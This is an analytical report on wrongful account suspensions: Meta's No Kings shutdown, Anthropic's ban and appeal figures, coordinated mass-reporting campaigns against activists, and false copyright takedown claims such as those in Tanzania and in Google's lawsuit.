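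Meta should also say who operated the tool. Stone's statement most naturally means that somebody had connected it to the coalition's own account. But Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, seems to have been thinking of visitors when he said that Meta should be able to handle "a legitimate surge in online traffic". If the requests came from visitors, Meta suspended the account they were reading, and anyone with a fast enough agent could take a rival's page offline. No published evidence suggests that this happened, and Meta could easily rule it out.

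The coalition also asked why the hashtag #NoKings stopped showing posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. If that happened, one account reading too fast would not be enough to explain it.

Many people suspected a political motive. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or allied groups had contacted it about No Kings, and the company responded only by pointing to Stone's second explanation. The watchdog group CREW (2026) requested records on whether the administration was involved. Five Democratic senators wrote to Zuckerberg to ask about the administration's involvement and whether a person or a machine had made the decision. IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026) points out that their letter does not establish that the administration directed the shutdown.

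Legum lists other Meta mistakes that affected Trump's critics. In September, for example, Instagram disabled the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. This list can't show bias unless someone also counts the mistakes that affected Trump's supporters. A better reason to ask about government contact is that in October 2025 Meta had removed, at the Justice Department's request, a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents.

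The senators and the attorneys general both wanted answers by October 29. Meta did not respond to questions from Wallace, whose article appeared on November 3, election day.

### How many accounts Anthropic bans

An agent also stops working if the company that provides its model bans the customer. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It had banned only 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The table compares the latest figures with those for two earlier half-years.

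| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.4% |

As with the social networks, neither percentage is an error rate, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. The 0.4% also depends on how many of the banned accounts belonged to real customers. If spammers had registered 10 million of them in bulk, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the rest.

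If each reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, or about 230 a day over the half-year, though some of those bans may date from 2025. The true number could be far higher. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million.

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled between the two latest periods. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans in the first half of 2026. Appeals per ban barely changed, so there is no sign that users became more selective about appealing. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them.

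Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location and breaking its terms of service as reasons for a ban, but it doesn't break down the 11.4 million bans by reason. Very few can be for child abuse, since the company sent only 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the same six months, about one for every 750 bans. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company uses its own detection systems and reports from users. A false report could therefore at least start an investigation.

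Users have to log in with the banned account to appeal. People on the Free, Pro and Max plans can also log in to export their data after a ban for breaking the usage policy. This could spare them some of the harm that Google did to the father in San Francisco.

### Russian passports and unsupported countries

Anthropic offers Claude only in certain countries, which do not include Russia or China. Companies can generally choose where they sell, so a ban on someone who uses Claude from Russia through a VPN, which hides a user's location, is not a false positive, even if that person has done nothing harmful.

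It is much less clear whether the company has correctly applied this rule to Russians living abroad. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collects complaints from people who say they lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport for an identity check. One was a paying customer who said he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Others said they lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by region and has no rule on citizenship. The company had not commented.

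A passport shows citizenship but is only weak evidence of where somebody lives. Suppose 70 of every 100 Russian passport holders who appear to connect from a supported country are actually in Russia. Banning all 100 would wrongly suspend the other 30. Anthropic could avoid many of those mistakes by asking for a visa or a lease.

According to Meduza, the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. This suggests Anthropic may be trying to establish where people live and accepting too few kinds of proof. The complaints can't show how often that happens, and some people with Chinese passports did pass the check.

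If location was the reason, Anthropic also gave at least one user the wrong explanation. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic said that automated systems had found many "signals" of usage policy violations and that staff had confirmed the findings. The letter did not specify the signals. Anthropic's rules on supported regions are in a separate policy, so someone who received this letter would probably try to defend what they had typed into Claude, when proof of address might have settled the matter.

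### Developers cut off from Claude

A ban can also stop a company's work. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a team that used Claude to restructure its code. The team had set up more than ten projects in Claude, with over ten thousand lines of design notes and records of earlier revisions. One Monday morning it found it had lost access. It appealed to Anthropic with business documents, received a standard rejection and said it had lost two weeks of work.

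Another developer documented a similar dispute on GitHub. Anthropic had disabled a paid Max subscription on October 3 without warning. It rejected the appeal by citing its usage policy but no specific clause, and said its answer to a further appeal was final.

Neither complaint proves that Anthropic made a mistake. The article gives only the developers' side and omits their location. If the team worked in China, the ban may have enforced the regional rule. The replies described in the complaints don't identify what the customer did, so they don't help an outsider decide whether Anthropic was wrong.

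Anthropic's 42,000 reversals are much better evidence of mistaken bans than the low success rate of appeals, since most appeals would also fail if most of the bans were correct. 新智元 takes the low rate as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the reversals involved businesses or how long those customers waited.

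Losing access to an agent can do more damage than losing access to a chatbot. Someone who only asks questions can switch to a competitor the same day, but a team may have built its work around one provider's agents and stored their instructions and project records in the suspended account. An agent stopped halfway through a job can also leave code that no longer runs. Teams can limit the damage by keeping their own copies of instructions and records, and by testing in advance whether another model can take over.

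Anthropic could reduce it further by telling a business which rule it has broken and giving it a day to save its work. The company should immediately stop an agent it suspects of breaking into other people's computers, but a question about where a customer lives can usually wait a day.

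## Mass reporting campaigns against activists and creators

In a mass reporting campaign, people who want to silence a critic coordinate abuse reports to get the critic's account suspended. They organize many reports because a single one often achieves little on social networks, although one company's complaint was enough to take itch.io offline for a night. Facebook has removed networks that mass-reported government critics in Pakistan and Vietnam, and a county office of China's internet regulator coordinated such reports as part of its daily work.

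### Why many reports can look like strong evidence

If people are ten times as likely to report an abusive account as an innocent one, each report multiplies the odds of abuse by 10. If 1 account in 10,000 is abusive, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. One report raises the probability of abuse to about 0.1%, two to about 1%, three to about 9%, and four to about 50%.

Multiplying the odds for each new report works only if the reporters decided independently. The multiplier for a second report is the chance of receiving it if the account is abusive, divided by the chance of receiving it if the account is innocent, with both chances calculated given that the first report has already arrived. If a coordinator asks three friends to report someone, they will do so whether or not the person has broken a rule. The two chances are then equal, so the multiplier is 1 and the friends' reports don't change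 the odds. The four reports count as one and leave the probability of abuse near 0.1%. If the coordinator chose the target for its opinions, even the first report may be no evidence of abuse.

Even rare mass reporting campaigns can ruin a rule that suspends accounts based on the number of reports. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of them abusive, and suspends any account that gets four reports. Four people see each account, and each person independently reports every abusive account they see and 10% of the innocent ones. The rule then suspends all 10,000 abusive accounts and about 9,999 innocent ones, so about half of the suspended accounts are abusive. If organized groups also target one in every thousand innocent accounts, the rule suspends about 100,000 more innocent accounts, and the abusive share falls to about 8%.

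Raising the limit for automatic suspension to 100 reports would protect people who attract a few complaints by chance. It would do little against a group with hundreds of members, and someone who privately threatens one person would never get enough reports to reach the limit.

### Pakistan, 2020

On August 31, 2020, Facebook removed 741 pages, groups and accounts, 107 of them on Instagram, that it traced to people in Pakistan. The company said most of them had taken part in coordinated reporting of people who criticized Pakistan's government or supported India (Dawn, *Facebook removes network of accounts, pages ‘operated from Pakistan’*). Three days earlier, Facebook had shared part of the network with the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose findings appear in *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020).

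The leaders seem to have chosen targets in small private groups, including one with three members and another with 22. They looked for accounts they considered hostile to Islam or to Pakistan's government and military, and also reported some belonging to Ahmadis, a religious minority. They then passed up to 80 profiles at a time to larger public groups, with links that opened Facebook's reporting form. The usual accusations were hate speech and being a fake account.

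Some groups told members to report only from fake accounts and to have at least two each, so 22 people could look like 44 separate users. Some also used a browser extension that filed reports automatically. It had more than 2,000 users and was still available in Google's store when the Stanford team published its findings.

Ordinary participants received no obvious reward and appear to have acted out of patriotism and religious duty. Nobody outside Facebook has established who directed them. One post honored a dead member who had supposedly worked with "agencies", which Grossman and colleagues took to mean the intelligence services or the military. But an admiring post about a comrade is weak evidence of state control, and the network's propaganda was cruder than that of an earlier network linked to the Pakistani military.

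The campaign's effect is also unclear. The network claimed more than 200 successes. The Stanford team found that 208 targeted profiles were offline but could not tell whether the reports were the reason. Many of those profiles appeared to have broken Facebook's rules by using deliberately insulting fake names. Two prominent targets, the human rights activist Mohammad Jibran Nasir and an Ahmadi association, were still online.

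The network's success rate can't be calculated from the 208 offline profiles without the total number of targets. If the network reported 300 profiles, it may have been very effective, but if it reported 20,000, about 1% were offline, and some of those would have disappeared anyway. Facebook could estimate the effect by comparing how many targets it suspended in the week before and the week after each list of names went out.

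### Vietnam, 2021

Vietnamese activists complained for years before Facebook acted. The Intercept's *Facebook Lets Vietnam’s Cyberarmy Target Dissidents, Rejecting a Celebrity’s Plea* (2020) describes how Mai Khoi, a singer and democracy activist, spent two years warning the company about a group that worked together to get dissidents removed. The group had thousands of members, including police and soldiers. Facebook told her that the group did not break its rules.

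In July 2021, after Reuters asked about similar activity, Facebook removed a group called E47, which had mobilized soldiers and civilians to report posts they disliked. A Facebook source connected the group to Force 47, the Vietnamese military's online propaganda force, according to the Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2021). Many other Force 47 accounts stayed up because their operators used their real names and so complied with Facebook's policies.

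That December, Meta announced that it had also removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against individual activists and other critics of the government (Gleicher, 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*). Meta did not say who ran it. The complaints came mainly from real people's accounts and duplicates of those accounts, so a search for fake accounts would have missed much of the campaign.

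The most common accusation was impersonation. According to Meta's full report, quoted in *Incident I00082* (an entry in a catalog of influence campaigns), many operators changed the name and gender on a fake account to resemble the target, then reported the real account as the fake. The two accounts would look alike to a reviewer. Their ages would be better evidence than their names or pictures, since the genuine account is usually older.

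Nguyen Van Dai, founder of the activist group Brotherhood of Democracy, said abusers had got his Facebook account suspended five times in 2021, for about a month each time (Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*). Meta confirmed that a network of accounts targeted activists but not that it caused his suspensions. If it did, Facebook did not treat its earlier mistakes as a reason to doubt later complaints, so getting his account back gave him little protection.

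Activists told Keeton-Olsen that the harassment never stopped (*The Vietnamese military has a troll army and Facebook is its weapon*, 2023). It also reached people outside Vietnam who wrote in Vietnamese. Another network, which Facebook removed in 2022, coordinated thousands of false complaints in a group ostensibly about cooking. The network had about 200 accounts and mainly targeted people in Ukraine and Russia, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022).

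### A local government office in China

The best inside account of mass reporting comes from a study in The China Quarterly. Its researchers spent three months in the summer of 2022 in a county-level office of China's internet regulator, in an unnamed, prosperous eastern city. They watched the staff, took daily notes and interviewed 42 current and former workers, including people on loan from other departments.

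The office had seven permanent employees to monitor more than 60 platforms for a district of over half a million people. Regulators in Beijing can pressure social media companies directly, but a county office has no power to order a post removed. Its staff could ask their superiors for help, but that would make them look incompetent. They therefore used the ordinary "Report" button from their personal accounts, without revealing that they were officials.

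At first, these reports often failed because the platforms give less weight to accounts that frequently report others without good reason, and the staff had already made too many such reports from their own accounts. The staff welcomed the visiting researchers warmly, partly because the researchers' phones had accounts that had not yet reported anyone.

The office also assembled a team of almost 100 people, most of them young civil servants from other offices, who reported the same post within a short time. In emergencies, they asked relatives and friends to join in. The office kept a spreadsheet of members' passwords so that colleagues could report from their accounts, without asking them, while they were off duty. One person could therefore send reports from several accounts.

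In one week, the team targeted 301 posts and the platforms removed 286 of them (95%), according to the office's own weekly summary. The researchers considered such results typical of what they observed and estimated that the 301 targets represented several thousand individual reports.

The office had reason to present its work favorably because its superiors compared it with other offices. The figure also covers posts, not accounts, and there is no comparable rate for posts that only one person reported, so we can't calculate how much the coordination added. One officer believed that platforms skip review when enough reports arrive at once, but the researchers could not confirm this without access to the platforms' systems.

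The researchers expect their findings to apply to most mid-sized Chinese cities and counties, though perhaps not to rural areas or the cities where big technology companies are based. The findings are much weaker evidence about other countries. A Chinese platform that leaves up a post risks trouble with the government, so removing a harmless post is safer than defending it. In the simple cost rule, C_missed is high, so the threshold is low.

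Much of what the team reported was trivial, including jokes about a new mayor's clothes, videos of teenagers smoking at school and newlyweds' complaints about house prices. National censors would have ignored most of it. Most of the 95% were therefore false positives under ordinary rules against abuse.

### What targets can know

The target of a mass reporting campaign usually sees only the suspension. In 2024, the Journal of Online Trust and Safety published two studies that asked targets about their experience. *Online Harassment in Authoritarian and Semi-democratic States* (Zhang, 2024) introduces both studies and notes that there is little research on the people who take part in such campaigns.

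*Wangbao (Cyberbullying) and Jubao (Reporting)* (Fang, 2024) examined 25 harassment campaigns against critics of the Chinese authorities, interviewed 13 targets and surveyed 52 journalists and other content creators. Six of the 13 interviewees said they had been mass-reported. They knew because they had seen posts urging people to report them, or because the platform had told them that many users had reported them. This is good evidence that the reports were made, but not that they caused a suspension.

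The interviewees said collective reporting often led to suspensions and was the most damaging thing ordinary users did to them. They found it very hard to tell whether the state was involved. Some judged by how long a campaign lasted, since spontaneous anger usually faded within days, while campaigns they believed the state supported could go on for more than a month. This method would not detect the county office's involvement, because the office tried to finish within minutes and deliberately imitated a crowd of annoyed citizens.

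The uncertainty is harmful because a state campaign can end in a police interrogation. More than half of the survey respondents feared that the authorities would cancel their parents' pensions, and four in five reported significant emotional distress. The survey covered politically motivated harassment in general, and respondents recruited one another, so these figures don't describe everyone who has been mass-reported.

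*Proactive Blocking through the Automated Identification of Likely Harassers* (Gazia, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2021 interviews with six Kashmiri activists, two in Kashmir and four in the United States. Many said that Hindu nationalists mass-reported accounts on Twitter, now X, and that suspensions followed. The less prominent activists had seen this happen to others but had not experienced it themselves. Twitter suspended the movement Stand with Kashmir twice in 2021 and 2022. One activist blamed the repeated flags on organized opponents or bots, but could not tell which.

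Creators with no political cause have the same problem. Meisner (2023) interviewed mass-reported social media creators for *The weaponization of platform governance* and found that they had few places to turn for help. Carolina Are, a researcher at Northumbria University, held workshops in 2023 with 45 users affected by malicious reporting or account deletion. Her research has found that sex workers, LGBTQ users and people who post nude or body-positive images are among those most affected. These groups often post close to the limits of what platforms allow, so a hostile report is more likely to succeed. For the same reason, a platform's own classifier might have removed the posts without any report.

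The researchers looked for people who had suffered from harassment or suspensions, so these studies can't show how often mass reporting works. A target may never notice 500 reports that the platform rejected. The most useful argument in an appeal is that the complaints came from one group, but the interviews show that targets can rarely make it because only the platform has the evidence.

### Ethiopian creators and TikTok

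In March 2026, Ethiopian creators accused rivals and opponents of using mass reports to remove them from TikTok. *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* (Sugebo, 2026), written for the organization Inform Africa, describes the case of Adonay Berhane, TikTok's most-followed creator in the country, with 5.4 million followers. On March 14, he posted what he said might be his last video, after TikTok had removed many of his others. He said he had only been speaking calmly about life and healing. Other creators reported sudden suspensions of accounts that had never broken a rule.

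TikTok rejected the article's description of its moderation. In a statement published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*, the company said it acts on "violations of our rules, not the number of reports", and that it reviews reported videos, notifies users of any action and reverses its decision if an appeal reveals a mistake.

Even if that is true, mass reporting could still work. Suppose TikTok's review wrongly finds a violation in 1% of innocent videos. If a group reports 200 different innocent videos by one creator, TikTok will wrongly remove two on average and has an 87% chance of removing at least one. Each removal would follow from a supposed violation, but TikTok might never have reviewed those videos without the reports. The Pakistani network did something similar when it told members to report the profile photo, the cover photo and other parts of the same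 account separately.

Causes other than coordinated reporting could also explain the removals. Sugebo points out that AI models have had little training data in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo, so they process these languages less accurately. A classifier that makes errors in Amharic could remove many videos without any user reports, and a software change could cause a sudden wave of removals, as happened at Meta in June 2025. A creator as popular as Berhane would also receive many uncoordinated reports. If one follower in 100,000 independently reported a video, TikTok would receive 54 reports.

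TikTok has the data to distinguish these explanations. For each removed video, it could check whether a report or its own software started the review, whether the same accounts had reported several of the creators, and whether the removal survived an appeal. Its statement included none of this. The creators have not produced posts or messages that show anyone organizing a campaign, although such evidence exists for campaigns in Pakistan and Vietnam.

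### Suspensions for sale

Sugebo also reports persistent claims that people in Ethiopia sell account takedowns, but writes that the claims need verification. TikTok replied that the article had no concrete evidence of such services beyond a few anecdotes. The evidence from Vietnam is better, since Meta found that members of the network advertised abusive services in their profiles. Meta did not report how many customers they had or whether the services worked.

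An advertisement is poor proof that a seller can get anyone suspended, because the seller can take credit for any account that happens to disappear, much as the Pakistani groups did, and the customer cannot check. The trade still matters because it would let someone without followers or political allies start a mass reporting campaign. A business rival could have a motive to start one, especially against a creator whose income depends on one account.

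### Ignoring the number of reports

A platform can choose to use reports only to decide what to review, and then judge the content without regard to how many people complained. TikTok says it does this. If Facebook had done this in Vietnam, a thousand complaints about a harmless political post would have counted for no more than one. To limit repeated reviews, the platform should also record that it has cleared a post, and reopen the case only if a report contains something new.

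The number of reports is sometimes the best evidence against an account. A seller who takes money and sends nothing may have an ordinary page, and each buyer knows about only one lost payment. If 50 unconnected buyers complain, the seller is probably a fraud, even though a reviewer will find nothing wrong with the page. A platform that ignores the number of reports would tell all 50 buyers that it had found no violation.

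Report counts also help a platform find urgent cases quickly. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* describes writers and journalists whose reports of real harassment seem to lead to no action. A platform may act too late if a dozen colleagues report a threat against a journalist and it puts the case in the same queue as a single complaint about spam.

A compromise is to let reports move a case up the queue but never trigger a suspension by themselves. Two of the Kashmiri activists made a similar proposal, that Twitter stop automatically banning mass-reported accounts. The rule would need an exception for posts that software can recognize as dangerous, such as known images of child abuse. Otherwise an abuser could stay online longer by getting many friends to report him.

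### Weighting reporters by past accuracy

A platform can also give each reporter a separate multiplier. Someone whose earlier reports were usually right might keep the multiplier of 10, while someone who reports innocent and abusive accounts equally often would get 1. If two of the four reporters in the first example get a multiplier of 1, the probability of abuse falls from 50% to 1%. European law goes further and requires online platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones.

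The Chinese platforms' version partly worked, since the officials' reports lost their effect, but it also drove the office to recruit a hundred other people. New accounts are a weak point because they have no record. If a platform gives each one a cautious multiplier of 2, fourteen of them still raise the probability of abuse above 50%. If it gives them 1, it ignores the first report from a teenager who joined last week and is reporting a predator.

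Accuracy is also hard to measure. Platforms usually count a report as accurate if they removed the post, so a successful campaign improves its members' records. By that measure, the Chinese team was right 95% of the time. Platforms should base the scores on cases checked by an independent reviewer, and lower them when an appeal succeeds.

The same mistake can hurt honest people. One of Fang's interviewees reported her attackers to Weibo, which took no action. If Weibo scored reporters by their results, those complaints would have given her reports less weight the next time somebody threatened her. People who face the most abuse file the most reports, so a rule that penalizes frequent reporting would affect them first. Quint and colleagues (2026) note that many users already give up on a report when the categories are unclear or the outcome is uncertain. A hidden score that makes reports less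 effective would give them another reason to give up.

IFEX, a network of free expression groups, points out that good user reports provide data for training automated systems. False reports that succeed could therefore also train a classifier to later remove similar posts that nobody has reported.

### Detecting coordination

Mass reporting does damage because platforms treat connected reports as independent, so the most direct defense is to check whether reports are connected. Two reports arriving in the same minute are weak evidence of this, since many people may have just seen the same post. The evidence is much stronger if the same 40 accounts have also reported the same ten other people, who have nothing in common except their politics.

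The wording of reports can also help reveal coordination. Laufer and Grupen studied the flood of spam to the US immigration hotline by converting each call record into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for records with similar meanings. The spam covered a far wider range of topics than the real reports, but the messages within each topic resembled one another, which suggested organized campaigns. This clue is becoming less useful because a language model can easily word the same accusation in many ways. Many reporting forms also ask users only to choose a category, which leaves no wording to compare.

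People with honest complaints also coordinate their reports. Victims of a fraud may meet in a support group and all report the seller on the same evening. Friends of a harassed journalist may share links to the threats and ask one another to report them. Their reports would look much like those of the Vietnamese network. Meta's definition of mass reporting covers only people who work together to get something "incorrectly taken down", so Meta has to decide whether the complaint is true before it can apply the definition.

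Gazia and colleagues built a program that could in principle identify hostile reporters. They trained it on the accounts their interviewees followed and those they had blocked for harassment, using what the accounts wrote and whom they were connected to. It was 97% effective at recognizing the blocked accounts. They designed it to filter what a user sees. Using it to discount reports would be risky, because a program trained on two political camps may partly detect which side someone is on, and a Hindu nationalist can also truthfully report a threat.

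Punishing everyone in a coordinated group would therefore create false positives too. It is safer to treat connected reports as one report and review the content once, carefully. The defrauded buyers' separate complaints would then count for less than they should, but the buyers could make up for this by sending receipts, which strangers with a political grudge would have to forge. The platform should also tell the reported user that the complaints appear to be connected, without naming anyone, so that the user can raise it in an appeal.

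Attackers can respond by switching to complaints that the platform has a stronger legal reason to address, as a campaign in Tanzania did with copyright.

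## False copyright claims used to remove accounts

A platform may have to pay damages if it ignores a copyright complaint, while ignoring an ordinary abuse report risks bad publicity. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, shields online services from paying for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove material after a proper complaint. One false copyright claim can therefore be more useful than hundreds of hate speech reports to someone who wants to silence a critic or hurt a competitor.

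### From notice to termination

The procedure starts with a takedown notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the sender must sign it, give contact details, and identify both the original work and the alleged copy. The sender must also state a good faith belief that nobody authorized the use. The only statement made under penalty of perjury is that the sender owns the copyright or may act for the owner. Someone who owns a video and wrongly calls a critical review of it an infringement therefore doesn't risk perjury.

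Complying with a valid notice is voluntary, but a service that refuses can lose its immunity. To comply, the service has to remove the material "expeditiously" and tell the user. The law sets no deadline in hours, though the Copyright Office expects larger services to act faster.

A service must also have a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" to keep its immunity, and companies generally state in their terms of service when they will do this. If a company counts every notice as an infringement, someone who has never infringed can lose their account after a few accusations. In the summer of 2026, YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, an independent news outlet in Georgia, over copyright claims against three videos. One video showed luxury handbags belonging to a politician's wife, according to OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), which Monitori helped report.

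The user can send a counter-notice with their name, address and phone number. In it, they must consent to be sued in a US federal court and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they believe the removal was a mistake. The service sends a copy to the claimant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant files a lawsuit, so even a user who responds immediately can expect to wait two weeks. If the user doesn't respond, the material stays down, much as itch.io's registrar treated a missing reply as a reason to suspend.

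Anyone who knowingly files a false infringement claim or counter-notice is liable for the damage and legal fees it causes.

### Why one claim can be enough

Google's *Complaint* (2023), which began a lawsuit against two senders of false notices, explains why such notices succeed. The company receives requests against more than 600 million web addresses a year and often has to rely on what claimants tell it, so a fraudulent request that contains all the required elements will probably trigger a removal.

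People who organize mass reports have to make a violation look likely, but a copyright claimant can succeed with much weaker evidence because the law has lowered the platform's threshold for removing posts. Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $10 in lost advertising and customer support, while ignoring a valid notice costs it an average of $990 in legal risk. If the platform considers only its own losses, it should remove a post whenever the chance that the claim is valid exceeds 1%.

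One takedown notice can also affect many projects. *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, an article on the copyright and piracy news site TorrentFreak, reports that GitHub processed 2,661 notices in 2025, affecting 47,228 software projects. That is about 18 per notice, probably because some notices targeted projects that many users had copied. GitHub also welcomed *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court ruling on when providers are liable for their users' infringement. If the ruling reduces providers' legal risk, they may become more willing to reject doubtful notices.

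### Tanzania, 2020

In October 2020, Twitter suspended the account of Kigogo, an anonymous Tanzanian whistleblower with nearly 400,000 followers, because of more than 300 copyright complaints. Days earlier, Kigogo had tweeted about an alleged plan by the ruling party to tamper with ballots in the October 28 election. Twitter suspended the account twice, for a total of 12 days, according to the BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'*. Twitter also suspended five other prominent accounts after copyright complaints.

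According to *The New Copyright Trolls* (Grossman, Giles and colleagues, 2021), the attackers made the complaints look valid by copying tweets critical of the ruling party onto websites and backdating the copies, so that the activists appeared to have copied the websites. Fake accounts posing as Tanzanians and South Africans then filed the claims. Kigogo told the BBC that the attackers had copied more than 1,000 tweets in one such case.

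A reviewer who compared a tweet with the website would have found a perfect match, which would seem to confirm the accusation, but the website's date was false. Twitter had a reliable record of when each tweet appeared, while the website's date came from the accuser, so Twitter should have asked for independent evidence that the page was older. The 300 complaints didn't depend on volume to be convincing, as mass reports do, because each could count as a separate violation under a repeat-infringer policy.

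The Stanford Internet Observatory later examined the network using data from Twitter. The websites' code showed that the operators had worked on the pages days after the dates displayed on them. In December 2021, Twitter announced that it had suspended 268 accounts. More than half had no followers, which a copyright claim doesn't require.

The counter-notice was of little use to Kigogo. Twitter asked for an address and phone number, which it said it would share with the complainant. Kigogo refused because Tanzanian officials had publicly said they were looking for the person behind the account. The appeal could have given the attackers contact details that were more useful to them than the suspension. Under the legal timetable, a counter-notice filed on or after October 14 also could not have restored a tweet before election day.

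Twitter reinstated the accounts shortly after the journalist Maria Sarungi Tsehai wrote an open letter to its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and the digital rights group Access Now helped the users. It also verified some of the accounts. Kigogo said that before the letter, contacting Twitter had been like "dealing with bots not humans".

Access Now had handled nine Tanzanian cases by December 2020. Techdirt (2021) quotes an earlier Access Now statement that its helpline had received reports of hundreds of takedown demands against activists. The article adds that the network also targeted an opposition politician.

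Nobody has publicly proved that the Tanzanian government ran the campaign. Kigogo suspected the country's intelligence service, and the government did not answer the BBC's questions. Twitter described the network only as supportive of the government. Many of the network's fake personas had previously posed as Russians, so whoever ran it may have hired a contractor in a Russian-speaking country. The timing and targets suit the government's interests, but they would also suit a wealthy supporter of the ruling party.

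### How many notices are invalid

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), the best-known attempt to measure bad takedown notices, is now a decade old. It drew on interviews with rights holders and online services, and on notices from Lumen, a Harvard project that collects takedown requests. The data covered 288,675 notices from six months, according to a summary of *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017). According to WILMap (2016), the researchers closely analyzed about 4,000 notices.

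TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reports that the study found 28% of requests questionable. Some of these were badly formatted or named sites that no longer existed. Others concerned a subject that copyright doesn't cover, or a use that the law might allow, such as criticism or news reporting. "Questionable" is therefore much broader than "fraudulent", and a request to remove a dead page harms almost nobody. Karaganis said that people who wrote notices themselves made even more mistakes on average than automated senders, but that automation produced too many notices for meaningful human review.

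Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google paid for the study and that most of the notices were addressed to Google. The second objection matters more, because the 28% figure can't be assumed to hold for other services. Recent figures show how much services differ.

| Service | Period | Requests counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
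| WordPress.com | July to December 2025 | 2,431 notices | 86% rejected |
| YouTube's public form | July to December 2023 | Individual videos | 86% removed, 6% abusive, 6% otherwise invalid |
| Google Search | 2025 | Over 5 billion web addresses | 54% removed, 35% not yet in the index, 3% refused |
| Microsoft's Bing | January to June 2026 | 255 million web addresses | 99.7% removed |

Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* leaves out notices that failed a first check, which raises Bing's reported acceptance rate. Search engines also receive huge lists of pages on piracy sites, while WordPress.com hosts people's own writing. None of these percentages is an error rate, because a service can accept a false notice or reject a true one.

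A firm called Enforcity sent many of the notices that WordPress.com rejected. *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from Automattic, which runs the site, counts 838 AI-generated notices from Enforcity about content that did not exist there. Automattic suspects that such firms earn money for each report, valid or not. Enforcity told TorrentFreak that it was improving its checks and that Google removed 95.6% of the addresses it reported. That figure measures Google's decisions more than Enforcity's accuracy. Automattic rejected about 79% of the notices from other senders.

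Deliberate fraud is easier to see in YouTube's data. In 2025, its reviewers judged more than 6% of requests through the public form to be likely false claims of ownership, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Users contested about 267,000 removals, or 9.9%, which implies roughly 2.7 million removals in total. If the same share of requests led to removal as in 2023, people attempted about 190,000 false claims. This estimate excludes false claims that succeeded, because YouTube counts a request as abusive only when it catches and rejects it.

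YouTube says common abusers of its copyright tools include people who pretend to have created something first, impersonators, competitors, and people trying to remove criticism. It says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of these tools.

Counter-notices usually work if YouTube accepts them, but it rejects most. In the second half of 2023, it forwarded only 21% to the claimant. Some of the rejected ones lacked an address, and others argued, for example, that the uploader had credited the owner, which isn't the same as having permission. Fewer than 1% of counter-notices led to a lawsuit. The other claims may still have been valid, because a lawsuit can easily cost more than a video is worth.

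Lumen's researchers looked for false claims against journalism and found about 34,000 requests from 30 senders against 550 domains, mostly news sites, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). Many of the articles concerned corruption or sexual harassment. The data cover June 2019 to January 2022, and according to a York University page about them, 99.2% of the attempts failed. About 300 succeeded, or about ten per sender. Google was evidently good at recognizing these attempts, but the researchers may also have missed forgeries that were convincing enough to fool Google.

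Politicians can also use copyright claims to remove content without faking an earlier original. Press Gazette reports that Nicaraguan media received takedown requests for publishing speeches by President Daniel Ortega, on the grounds that they did not own the copyright. The platforms eventually restored the videos. The dispute was about whether the media could use the speeches, so checking who published first would not have resolved it.

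### Google sues two senders

In November 2023, Google sued Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, two men it believed lived in Vietnam. It accused them of using at least 65 Google accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly to remove rival T-shirt sellers from its search results. It suspected them of targeting another half a million addresses.

Many of the notices were crude. The senders claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, and sometimes entered "TESTTT" as the company name. Google still removed a significant number of the pages until it or their owners noticed the fraud. One large advertiser, which had more than 35,000 web addresses targeted, lost over $5 million in revenue during the 2022 holiday season. Google estimated that it lost $2 million to $3 million from that customer.

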